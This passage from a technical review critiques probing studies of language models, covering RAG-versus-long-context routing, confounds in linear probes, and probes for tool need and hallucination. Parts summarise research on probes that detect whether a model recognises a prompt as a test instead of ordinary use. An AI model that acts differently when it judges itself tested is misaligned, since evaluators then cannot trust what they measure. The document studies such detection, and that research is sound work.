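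The distilled model's written choices beat it, at 0.69 against 0.60. They also beat the probe on the same model's hidden states, which makes sense if the probe used the end of the prompt, because the router then writes about 670 tokens before it decides. For the undistilled model, the probe does better, scoring 0.625 against at most 0.54 for the written choices. The probe may have gained this lead just by learning that RAG is the more common label, since always picking RAG would also beat the written choices. The lead therefore doesn't establish that the model's hidden states encode a better choice than the one it writes.

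### Free reasoning scores below chance

With the free-reasoning prompt, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B got 57 of 144 predictions right, an accuracy of 0.396. Random guessing with even odds would score that low less than 1% of the time, and reversing every prediction would have raised the accuracy to 0.604. The probe on Qwen3-8B also scored below 0.5 with this prompt.

Missing information in the hidden states can't be the whole explanation, since the probe should then score 0.50 to 0.55. The probe's decision boundary may be badly placed. If the labels came from answers with reasoning, a probe that always predicted LC would score about 0.40, almost exactly the reported figure. With the other labels, an uninformative probe would have to predict LC for more than 80% of questions to score that low. A mismatch between the training and test data could have a similar effect.

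If the position of the boundary caused the low score for free reasoning, moving it would raise the score, and the hidden states from free reasoning could contain as much information about the ideal label as those from the structured prompt. The largest contrast in the table is therefore weak evidence that structured prompting reorganizes the hidden states. The contrast with the direct prompt is more trustworthy, but that difference is 1.8 standard errors.

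### The model's own choice

The most convincing result is in the own-choice column. With the structured prompt, undistilled Qwen3-1.7B picks LC for about 41% of LaRA's test questions, so always guessing RAG would predict its choice 59% of the time. The probe predicted it 76% of the time, a gain of about 25 questions out of 144, or four standard errors. If the 144 questions are typical, the hidden states carry information about what this model will choose.

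Distillation raised the probe's score to 80%, but the distilled model picks LC for only 22.7% of questions, so always guessing RAG would be right 77% of the time. The probe's lead over a constant guess shrank from about 25 questions to about 4, although Chen and colleagues interpret the high scores in this column as a clearer representation of the decision.

The direct prompt's scores of 0.64 and 0.66 are oddly low. A probe near the last layer should predict the choice almost perfectly, whether the choice is the model's next output or is already in the text. Random sampling of the choices could be part of the reason, since a probe can't predict the result of a random draw. Otherwise the probes were probably fitted poorly, in which case better ones might raise the ideal-label scores too.

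### Another model's answers

Chen and colleagues treat the ideal-label score as a measure of the probed model's own ability to route, although the label comes from Qwen3-235B's answers. A small model that doesn't see the passages or the rest of the document can predict the label only from general patterns, such as the tendency of comparison questions to favor LC. Knowing these patterns is useful for a router, but the phrase "optimal routing boundaries" suggests that the model knows more than that.

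The prompt also supplies some of these regularities. Chen and colleagues drew its guidelines from earlier studies of RAG and LC, yet they write that the structured prompt adds no new knowledge. The prompt also contains the rule that ties go to RAG, which is part of the definition of the ideal label. When they removed the decision rules, the router's LC share rose from 20.7% to 45.3% and its agreement with the ideal label fell from 0.68 to 0.57, but answer quality stayed at 3.38 out of 4. The 11-point difference in agreement therefore reflects lower cost rather than better answers.

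Labels based on Qwen3-1.7B's own answers would allow a more direct test of what the model's hidden states encode about the model itself. The test set would need to be larger, because only 18% of those labels are LC, or about 26 out of 144.

### Document and question type

The argument that the probe doesn't rely on categories has two weaknesses. First, the structured prompt, which begins by asking the model to identify the question type, raises the probe's score on question type from 36 correct to 60, a gain of 24 questions compared with 15 on the ideal label. Li and colleagues found that the better option on LaRA depends partly on question type, so a hidden state that encodes the type more clearly would help a probe predict the ideal label even if nothing else had changed. Second, distillation raises the score on document type by 9 questions, compared with 2 for the ideal label, though the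 document type score barely changes between the direct and structured prompts.

The other weakness is that the prompt states both types in plain words. A model can attend to those words at any point in its reasoning, so they can affect its decision even if a linear probe can't read them from the last token. With the direct prompt, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B scored exactly 0.25 on question type, below the 0.32 that it would get on the full test split by always guessing "location". The model still had access to the question type despite this low score, because the type was in the prompt.

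The document probe's target is also unclear. Chen and colleagues list seven classes, but LaRA has only three: novels, papers and financial statements. If the probe was predicting these three, always guessing "novel" would score 0.387, close to the best probe's 0.396.

### Best-of-N sampling

The behavioral half of the argument uses Best-of-N sampling, in which a model is given the same choice *N* times. With the direct prompt, accuracy rose from about 0.53 for one sample to 0.87 for eight. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge needed for correct routing but uses it only some of the time. With the structured prompt, accuracy was already 0.70 for one sample, and it rose to 0.83 for four and 0.87 for eight.

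They don't spell out how they scored a set of samples, but a majority vote can't have produced these numbers. If single samples are right 53% of the time, the most that a majority of eight could achieve is about 0.66, with ties broken at random. A question must therefore have counted as correct if any sample was correct. Under that rule, a coin that chooses between RAG and LC scores

$$1-0.5^N = 0.50,\ 0.75,\ 0.94,\ 0.996 \quad\text{for } N=1,\,2,\,4,\,8$$

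The coin has no routing ability, and yet with eight samples it beats both prompts.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, raise the same objection to mathematics benchmarks. If a model solves problem *i* with probability $p_i$ per attempt, its score with *k* attempts on *T* problems is

$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

This approaches 1 as *k* grows, if no $p_i$ is zero. On one set of probability problems, with only 30 different answers in the test set, an untuned model reached a perfect score after 8,192 attempts. Routing has two possible answers, so a perfect score takes far fewer attempts.

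Dragoi and colleagues also compare a model that has a 50% chance on every problem with one that always solves half the problems and never the other half. Both score 0.5 with one attempt. With eight, the first scores 0.996 and the second still scores 0.5, although on two-way choices only the second does anything other than guess. They propose reporting the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. With τ = 0.75 and eight samples, random guessing would pass on only 14% of routing questions.

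The Best-of-N results do contain some information, though. With either prompt, all eight samples were wrong on 13% of questions, compared with 0.4% for a coin, so the choices aren't purely random. A simple way to fit the numbers is to suppose that the model is always right on some questions, always wrong on others, and flips a coin on the rest:

| Prompt | Always right | Coin flip | Always wrong |
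|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19% | 69% | 13% |
| Structured | 53% | 34% | 13% |

For the structured prompt, this predicts 0.85 with four samples, close to the reported 0.83. It also fits Chen and colleagues' description of the prompt as a stabilizer, since about half of the coin flips become reliably correct choices. Other patterns would fit too. A question the model gets right only one time in ten still has a 57% chance of counting as correct with eight samples, so the table may hide many choices that are nearly always wrong.

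### Pre-Route against Self-Route

The evidence that Pre-Route works as a router is much better, and it doesn't depend on the probes. The main comparison is with Self-Route, a method from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*. In Self-Route, the model always tries RAG first, with instructions to write "unanswerable" if the passages aren't enough. It receives the whole document only if it gives that answer. In the original tests, GPT-4o with Self-Route matched LC's average score while using 61% of the tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro used 38% of the tokens and scored 46.4, compared with 49.7 for LC and 37.3 for RAG.

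On LaRA, with Qwen3-235B answering without reasoning, the results were:

| Router | Answer quality (1–4) | Share sent to LC | Agreement with the ideal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 3.32 | 0% | 0.66 |
| Always LC | 3.46 | 100% | 0.34 |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41.1% | 0.56 |
| Pre-Route (Qwen3-235B as router) | 3.47 | 29.1% | 0.72 |

Pre-Route sends 29.1% of questions to LC and gets an average quality of 3.47, the same as always using LC. Sending a random 29.1% to LC would give about 3.36, so Pre-Route must be picking out many of the questions where LC helps. Self-Route sends 41.1% to LC and does hardly better than a random choice of the same share, which would give 3.38. When Qwen3-235B reasons before answering, Pre-Route scores 3.43, above the 3.38 of a random choice with the same LC share, while Self-Route scores 3.34, below the 3.39 of its random baseline.

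Self-Route does worst on hallucination questions, where it agrees with the ideal label 22% of the time, compared with 75% for the distilled Pre-Route model. This is because it treats missing evidence as a failure of retrieval. One question was whether a paper discussed a certain technique for language tasks, and the correct answer was that it didn't. Self-Route sent the question to LC, which gave the same answer at a higher price.

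Chen and colleagues report that a routing decision costs 0.076 US cents with Self-Route and 0.016 with the distilled model. This comparison is a little unfair to Self-Route because its routing call also produces the RAG answer. If we charge Pre-Route separately for that answer and assume documents of 100,000 tokens, a thousand questions would cost about $10.25 with Self-Route and $7.10 with the distilled model. Nearly all of the saving comes from sending fewer questions to long context.

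Pre-Route's quality advantage over Self-Route mostly disappears on LongBench-v2. Both methods got 50% right when Qwen3-235B reasoned before answering. Pre-Route, again with Qwen3-235B as router, sent 38.1% of questions to LC, compared with 46.6% for Self-Route. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller quality advantage to right-or-wrong grading, which doesn't penalize incomplete answers from RAG. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) describes a router that waits for evidence Pre-Route never receives. It starts a RAG answer and measures the model's uncertainty about the first tokens to estimate whether the passages are sufficient.

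### Reports that would settle the probe results

Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that the structured prompt and distillation produce a better router than Self-Route on LaRA. They also give good evidence that an undistilled model's upcoming choice is partly readable from its hidden states, and weaker evidence that the ideal label is. Most of what is missing could come from files that the experiments should already have produced:

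- The four counts of the confusion matrix and the AUROC for each ideal-label probe. These would show whether the probes beat always picking RAG and whether a misplaced boundary explains the 0.396.
- The source of the labels (answers with or without reasoning), the position of the hidden state, the regularization, and whether questions about one document appeared in both training and test sets.
- Each probe's prediction for each question, so that a paired test can compare the prompts.
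- The number of correct choices out of eight for every question in the Best-of-N experiment, alongside the distribution expected from a coin.
- The accuracy of a probe given only the metadata, and of one given the metadata and the hidden state together, on the same 144 questions.

Adding a structured-prompt row for Qwen3-8B or ideal labels based on the probed model's own answers would require new runs. A larger test set would help all of these comparisons. At an accuracy of about 0.64, it takes roughly 370 questions for a five-point lead over a fixed baseline to equal two standard errors, and more to detect that lead reliably.

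## Ruling out that the probe reads the input and not the decision

A confound is a feature of the input that correlates with the label and can explain a probe's success. If most LC questions in a routing dataset are about novels and most RAG questions are about long financial reports, a probe could predict the label from the document's length, its topic or the template of its opening lines, even if the model hadn't weighed the two options. When the questions come from several datasets, all of these features can vary together. High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound, because the random labels in a control task are unrelated to length or topic.

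The hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt, so in a sense every probe reads the input. The concern is that the probe reads a simple feature of the prompt that the hidden state would contain regardless of what the model was about to do.

Simple features vary widely in how well they predict a probe's target. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use. The chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, while prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) predicted whether a RAG answer made claims that the retrieved passages don't support. Answer length alone scored 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summarization, so length is worth checking separately for each task.

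### A classifier that sees only the text

The easiest control to run is a classifier trained on the text or metadata, without hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier trained on the question's text. That classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and word pairs that give more weight to the rarer ones. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a similar classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock phrases are strong clues.

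A text baseline can rule out only the features it includes as explanations for a probe's accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from early in an answer to predict whether the answer would turn out correct. On 412 answers that had stated no result within 48 tokens, predictions from the hidden states scored 0.758 and predictions from surface features scored 0.515. But answers are wrong more often when the prompt is long or the proof is deep, and the surface features did not include prompt length or proof depth. On a second set of questions, a baseline that included features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

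If the model has already started to answer, the baseline also needs the text written so far. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes.

If a text classifier matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the hidden states encode anything beyond what can be predicted from the text. The hidden states may still encode the decision, since a powerful classifier could work out the right decision from the same prompt, just as the model might.

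### Another model's hidden states

A second language model that reads the same question will also encode the question's topic and difficulty, but it has no access to the first model's internal state. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether models have private information about their own correctness. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the answering model, from the other two, or from an embedding model.

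On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. This was true for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their outcomes matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so information about one model's success also predicts another's.

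Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they still had none. The test is somewhat biased against the other model's probe, because if that model's hidden states contain private information about its own success, the information would push its probe toward the wrong prediction on every question in the subset. But this bias would require models to have such private information, so the factual result still supports the conclusion that they do.

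*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) also found no clear advantage for probing a model's own hidden states. A probe on one model's hidden states predicted that model's accuracy on different image conditions with a partial correlation of 0.44, and probes on two other models' hidden states predicted it with partial correlations of 0.35 and 0.33. The 0.09 advantage over the better of these two had a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28, which includes zero.

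Rathmayr and colleagues used this overlap to detect unsupported claims in RAG answers. They gave a finished answer, with its question and passages, to a model that hadn't written it, and probed that model's hidden states. The AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 across four reading models, on answers from six generators. A probe on the generator's own hidden states could therefore succeed at this task without detecting anything specific to how the generator produced the answer.

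For a decision probe, the equivalent test is whether Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's choices as well as Qwen's own do. If so, the probe may only be detecting which kinds of question lead models to make a particular choice.

### An untrained model

A probe can do well on layers that have learned nothing, as Alain and Bengio showed with a digit-recognition network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. With the trained word embeddings kept and all later layers randomized, a linear probe still explained about 38% of the variation at the last layer. The paper recommends comparing the probe's score on the trained model with the scores of probes trained on 100 random reinitializations.

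Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, probed for whether a passage is useful for answering a question, a label that matters for retrieval, and used models with random layers as a control. The probes had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.99 on trained models and 0.60 to 0.71 on the random ones. If half the passages were useful, always answering "useful" would score 0.67, so the random models may have contributed nothing.

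They also removed the question from the prompt. The share of useful passages that the probe ranked in its top 30% fell from 96–100% to 25–36%, close to the 30% expected by chance. This suggests that the probe depends on how the passage relates to the question. Part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar prompt format, though, since moving the question ahead of the passage cut the share on one dataset from 96% to about 70%.

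If a probe does better on a trained model than on an untrained one, training made the label easier to read from the hidden states. But training also teaches a model to recognize topics and templates, so this result isn't strong evidence against confounds.

### Matched pairs

A more direct control changes the label while keeping the input nearly the same. For routing, the inputs could be two questions about the same novel, one that a single passage answers and one that needs the whole plot. If the probe's predictions differ, the novel's length, topic and style can't explain the difference.

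*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset built this way to test whether hidden states encode three yes-or-no properties of a request: whether it requires outside information, processing such as arithmetic, or a change to the world such as a booking. Together, these properties define eight classes. The dataset has 210 scenarios with one request of each class, and all eight requests from a scenario stay on the same side of the split. A request's topic is therefore little help in predicting its class.

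Linear probes on four models got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. Half of the training requests came from benchmarks whose style can correlate with the class, so the probes could have relied partly on style to reach this score. A separate set of 220 requests with misleading wording is a harder test. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probes got 43 to 52 more requests right than the best of the text baselines, which included a sentence-embedding model. The hidden states therefore contain more than word cues. But the labels describe the request, so the result doesn't show what any of the models would decide to do.

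*Operational Proto-Introspection* also used pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question. This removes differences in difficulty between questions, and the hidden states still carried some signal about which answer was correct.

### New datasets

Testing a probe on a new dataset helps only if the confound relates to the label differently there. In the toy example where length correlated with the label, a new dataset in which long documents again suited LC would not have revealed which probes mostly measured length.

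*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) raises this objection to earlier work on probes that separate test prompts from ordinary use. Those probes generalized across datasets, but the test prompts in each dataset still looked like benchmark questions. Faulty labels can also produce a misleading signal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that rough rules for marking answers as correct created a probe signal that persisted in transfer tests.

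### A perfect probe for "reasoning mode"

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, present a striking case of a dataset that carries the label. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalizing from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Their 750 tasks came from three benchmarks, with 250 from each:

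| Benchmark | Label | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, logic problems | Deductive | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Inductive | 4 |
| αNLI, choosing the hypothesis that explains two observations | Abductive | 2 |

They turned off the model's thinking mode, recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer, and trained logistic probes with five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave *p* < 0.0002.

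They then checked whether format could explain this. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, necessarily, because source and mode are the same label under two names. The mode probe was still nearly perfect with only the two four-option benchmarks, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is oddly low, since a rule that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would get 500 of the 750 tasks right, or 67%.

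The main evidence is a residual analysis. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on what was left:

| Probe's target | Original hidden states | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
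| Reasoning mode | 100% | about 33.5% |
| Source benchmark | 100% | about 33.5% |

Chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains. As further evidence, they matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three modes, and the matches agreed with the label 42.5% of the time. They also ran a steering experiment, which found no significant effect.

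### Why the drop to chance was guaranteed

The residual analysis would have given this result even if the model did represent reasoning modes. If we regress hidden states on their source, the prediction for each task is the average hidden state of its source, so the residual is

$$r_i = h_i-\bar h_{s(i)}$$

where *s*(*i*) is the source of task *i*. These residuals average to zero within each source. Adding response length to an ordinary regression doesn't change that, and the number of options adds nothing because the source determines it. The ridge penalty leaves a small remainder. With 250 tasks per source, a penalty of 1 and only the source as a predictor, about 0.4% of the differences between source averages would survive.

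Since source and mode coincide, the three modes now have almost exactly the same average residual. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved what this means for a linear probe. Let *X* be the hidden state, *Z* the class, and ℒ any loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as log loss. If every class has the same mean, then for any weights *W* and offset *b*,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(b+WX,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],Z)\big]$$

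If every class has the same mean hidden state, then with a convex loss, no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss over the points in a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Because the class means are equal, the probe gives the same output at each of them, so its expected loss is at least that of a predictor that gives this output for every input. For log loss, the converse also holds, so if no linear probe beats the best constant guess, the class means must be equal.

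The toy example shows how the analysis can erase a real decision variable. Its hidden states store the decision along (1, 0) and document length along (1, 1). Suppose first that the LC questions (A and B) come from one benchmark and the RAG questions (C and D) from another. Then suppose instead that A and C come from one benchmark and B and D from the other, so that each benchmark has both labels. Subtracting each benchmark's average gives:

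| Question | Better option | Hidden state | Residual, source matches label | Residual, source crossed with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LC | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B | LC | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| C | RAG | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| D | RAG | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

When each benchmark contains only one label, the procedure makes A identical to C and B identical to D, which removes the decision and leaves only length. When each benchmark contains both labels, the same procedure removes length and leaves the decision perfectly readable.

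The theorem is about loss, and other measures can behave differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose one class has scores of −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both average zero, yet a cutoff at zero classifies six of the eight correctly, and the AUROC is 0.56. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because the weight that minimizes its loss is zero. A nonlinear probe might also separate the residuals, since classes with equal means can differ in spread or shape.

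Sahoo and colleagues have therefore shown that their design can't separate format from reasoning mode. This is a good reason to distrust the 100% score, but it doesn't show that format alone produced it. They acknowledge that regressing out source may remove real signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and response length. That would be less drastic, but it could still remove real signal for one class. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so regressing out the number of options would make their average the same as that of the other tasks. Regressing out response length is also risky, because different ways of reasoning could lead to responses of different lengths.

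### Crossing the label with the format

The remedy is to collect examples in which the label and the suspected confound vary independently. Devbunova did this for probes that separate test prompts from ordinary use in Llama-3.1-8B. The usual training data pairs benchmark questions with casual chat, so format and purpose coincide. Devbunova added conversational test prompts from a dialogue benchmark and had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. The original test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat requests, so Devbunova also matched the lengths of those two groups.

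These are the shares of prompts that probes at layer 24 classified as tests:

| Training data | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and ordinary chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions tracked the format of the request almost perfectly. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was relying on the template, not the formal tone. When the training data included all four groups, the probe classified nearly all requests correctly.

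The new probe may still not detect purpose. Both groups of ordinary requests came from the same collection of chats, and both groups of tests came from other datasets. Devbunova varied purpose independently of format but not of source, so the probe could have learned to recognize the typical content of those chats. A stronger check would evaluate the probe on ordinary requests and tests from sources not used in training.

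### Hallucination probes without the document

Removing part of the input shows how much a probe's score depends on it. Probes that separate correct RAG answers from hallucinated ones should compare the answer with the retrieved text. Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, applied the removal test to these probes by feeding existing answers through the model in three ways: with the question and context, with the question only, and with neither.

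On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a hidden-state probe with the full input reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. An uninformative classifier's AUPRC equals the share of positive examples. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above that baseline. If half the answers were hallucinated, for example, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer alone would score about 0.88.

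The rest of the signal needed the question or the context, so Magata and Shimomura call this a mixed case and not a pure artifact. The full probe also doesn't necessarily get 80.6% of its signal from the answer, because some information may be available both from the answer's wording and from comparing the answer with the document, and the probe could use either.

How well the answer alone works seems to depend on how the false answers were made. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to write them, the answer alone did almost as well as the full input. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, which has answers written by people and no retrieved context. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a leak in the data processing.

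An equivalent audit of a routing probe would remove the question and keep the document's metadata, then do the reverse. If the probe scored nearly as well with the metadata alone, its score would be little evidence of how the model judges individual questions.

### Predicting the need for retrieval from the question

Two studies of adaptive retrieval, in which a system retrieves only when the model needs help, offer evidence on whether internal signals add information beyond the question itself. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. It measured how well each method predicted whether the model would answer correctly without retrieval. The AUROCs below are for three of the methods: AdaptiveRAG, a classifier that reads only the question; SeaKR, which measures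 uncertainty from the model's internal states; and mean entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are as it answers.

| Dataset | AdaptiveRAG | SeaKR | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

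SeaKR clearly beats the question classifier on the first three datasets, which have mostly simple factual questions, but does worse on the other three, whose questions need several steps. Its 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would give 0.63, so they are informative but inverted. Mean entropy matches or beats the question classifier on five of the six datasets, but it requires the model to write an answer first. None of these three methods is a linear probe on the prompt, but the table suggests that the model's own signals add most on simple factual questions, which fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding of private information in factual recall.

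Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained uncertainty-based classifiers on one dataset to predict whether retrieval was needed, then tested them on another. Accuracy was often stable but sometimes fell sharply, and it never improved.

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, replaced the model's signals with 27 features, such as the question's type and how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and places it mentions. They report that, with the same model and datasets, at least one group of features matched the uncertainty methods on every dataset. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help, so they describe them as "more substitutive than complementary".

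The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they compared the accuracy of the final answers. On SQuAD, always retrieving gives 31.2% and never retrieving 17.6%. Systems based on external features retrieved for at least 95% of questions there, so they could match the uncertainty methods without predicting much. TriviaQA is a better test because retrieval slightly hurts on average:

| System on TriviaQA | Correct answers | Questions with retrieval |
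|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 63.6% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 61.0% | 100% |
| Question type | 64.0% | 29% |
| Maximum token entropy | 65.0% | 22% |
| Perfect knowledge of when to retrieve | 73.6% | 36% |

Using question type to decide when to retrieve gives 2 more correct answers out of 500 than never retrieving, and using entropy gives 7 more. Perfect knowledge would give 50 more. The 5-answer difference between the two methods is too small to show which is better. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the external feature that tied with the best uncertainty method was a "knowledgability" score, for which a language model is asked in advance how well it knows each entity. The score saves computation at run time but still depends on the model.

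Chen and colleagues' random forest on metadata has a similar weakness, since it didn't clearly beat a constant rule. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional measure, with question features as the baseline, would better test what the hidden state adds.

### Context or memory

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used probes to detect whether a model takes an answer from its prompt or from memory. They built prompts from Wikipedia passages that end with a cue for a name. If the model could recall the name without the passage, they removed every mention of it, so the model had to rely on memory. If the model couldn't recall the name, they left it in and removed a different name. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

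Brink and colleagues kept all of an article's examples on one side of the split. Text-only classifiers scored a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. A linear probe on a weighted average of all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name.

However, the name appears in the prompt in every context example and in none of the memory examples. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the answer repeats something in the prompt. The text-only classifiers received the passage but not the model's answer, so their results can't rule this out.

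The transfer results don't settle it either. The probe scored 0.92 to 0.98 or higher on SQuAD and 0.96 to nearly 1 on WebQuestions, but each dataset contains only one class. Every SQuAD prompt has a passage with the answer, and no WebQuestions prompt has a passage at all. Brink and colleagues added three tests:

- When they paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. It therefore doesn't just detect that a passage is present.
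- When the model knew the answer and the passage also supported it, the probe attributed 87% to context. It therefore doesn't just detect that the model knows the fact. A probe that detects repetition would give the same result in both of these tests.
- When they placed the right answer in an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724 and that of a small neural network to 0.541. This suggests that repetition explains part of the linear probe's success and most of the network's.

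The strongest evidence comes from ParaRel, a set of facts about entities. Each prompt contains a false statement that contradicts a fact the model has learned, and the label depends on whether the model repeats the false answer or gives the learned one. Every prompt has the same structure and contains a planted answer, so the probe cannot use either feature to predict the label. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without retraining, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe designed for such conflicts. The probe could still use topic, because models may give the learned answer more often for some kinds of fact than for others, and its performance varied a lot between categories of fact.

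## Separating the need for a tool from the decision to call it

Suppose a model uses a calculator for 21 + 59 and then multiplies 867 by 671 without one. Its hidden states may incorrectly encode which problem it can solve alone, or they may encode this correctly but the model doesn't act on it. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by probing the same hidden states for the necessity label (whether the model needs the tool) and the own-choice label (whether it calls the tool). Two studies from May 2026, by Sun and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, conclude that models often encode when they need a tool but don't act on that information.

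### The When2Tool benchmark

Sun and colleagues built When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. Fifteen have single-step tasks, and the other three chain three steps together. The environments cover three reasons for needing a tool:

| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is too large | 20 + 20 | Correlation between two long lists of numbers |
| The model lacks the fact | Year of the first Moon landing | Year of an invented treaty |
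| There are too many steps to trace | Output of a one-line program | Output of a program with 20 iterations |

Without tools, the six models scored an average of 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones. With tools and a neutral prompt, the models called tools far more often than necessary; Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged calls also reduced the useful ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then produced no valid call.

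The probe predicted whether a model would fail a task without tools. Sun and colleagues trained it on 900 single-step tasks and tested it on 2,250 others:

| Model | AUROC, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rule that knows only the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.77 |
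| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 | 0.74 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from each model's accuracy without tools at each level. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy for all 18 environments together. On the chained tasks, separate probes trained on 180 examples scored between 0.80 and 0.97.

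### How far visible problem size explains the signal

Difficulty level alone can't explain these scores. On every model, the probe scores at least 0.15 higher than the rule that uses only difficulty level, and it still ranks tasks well when they all have the same level.

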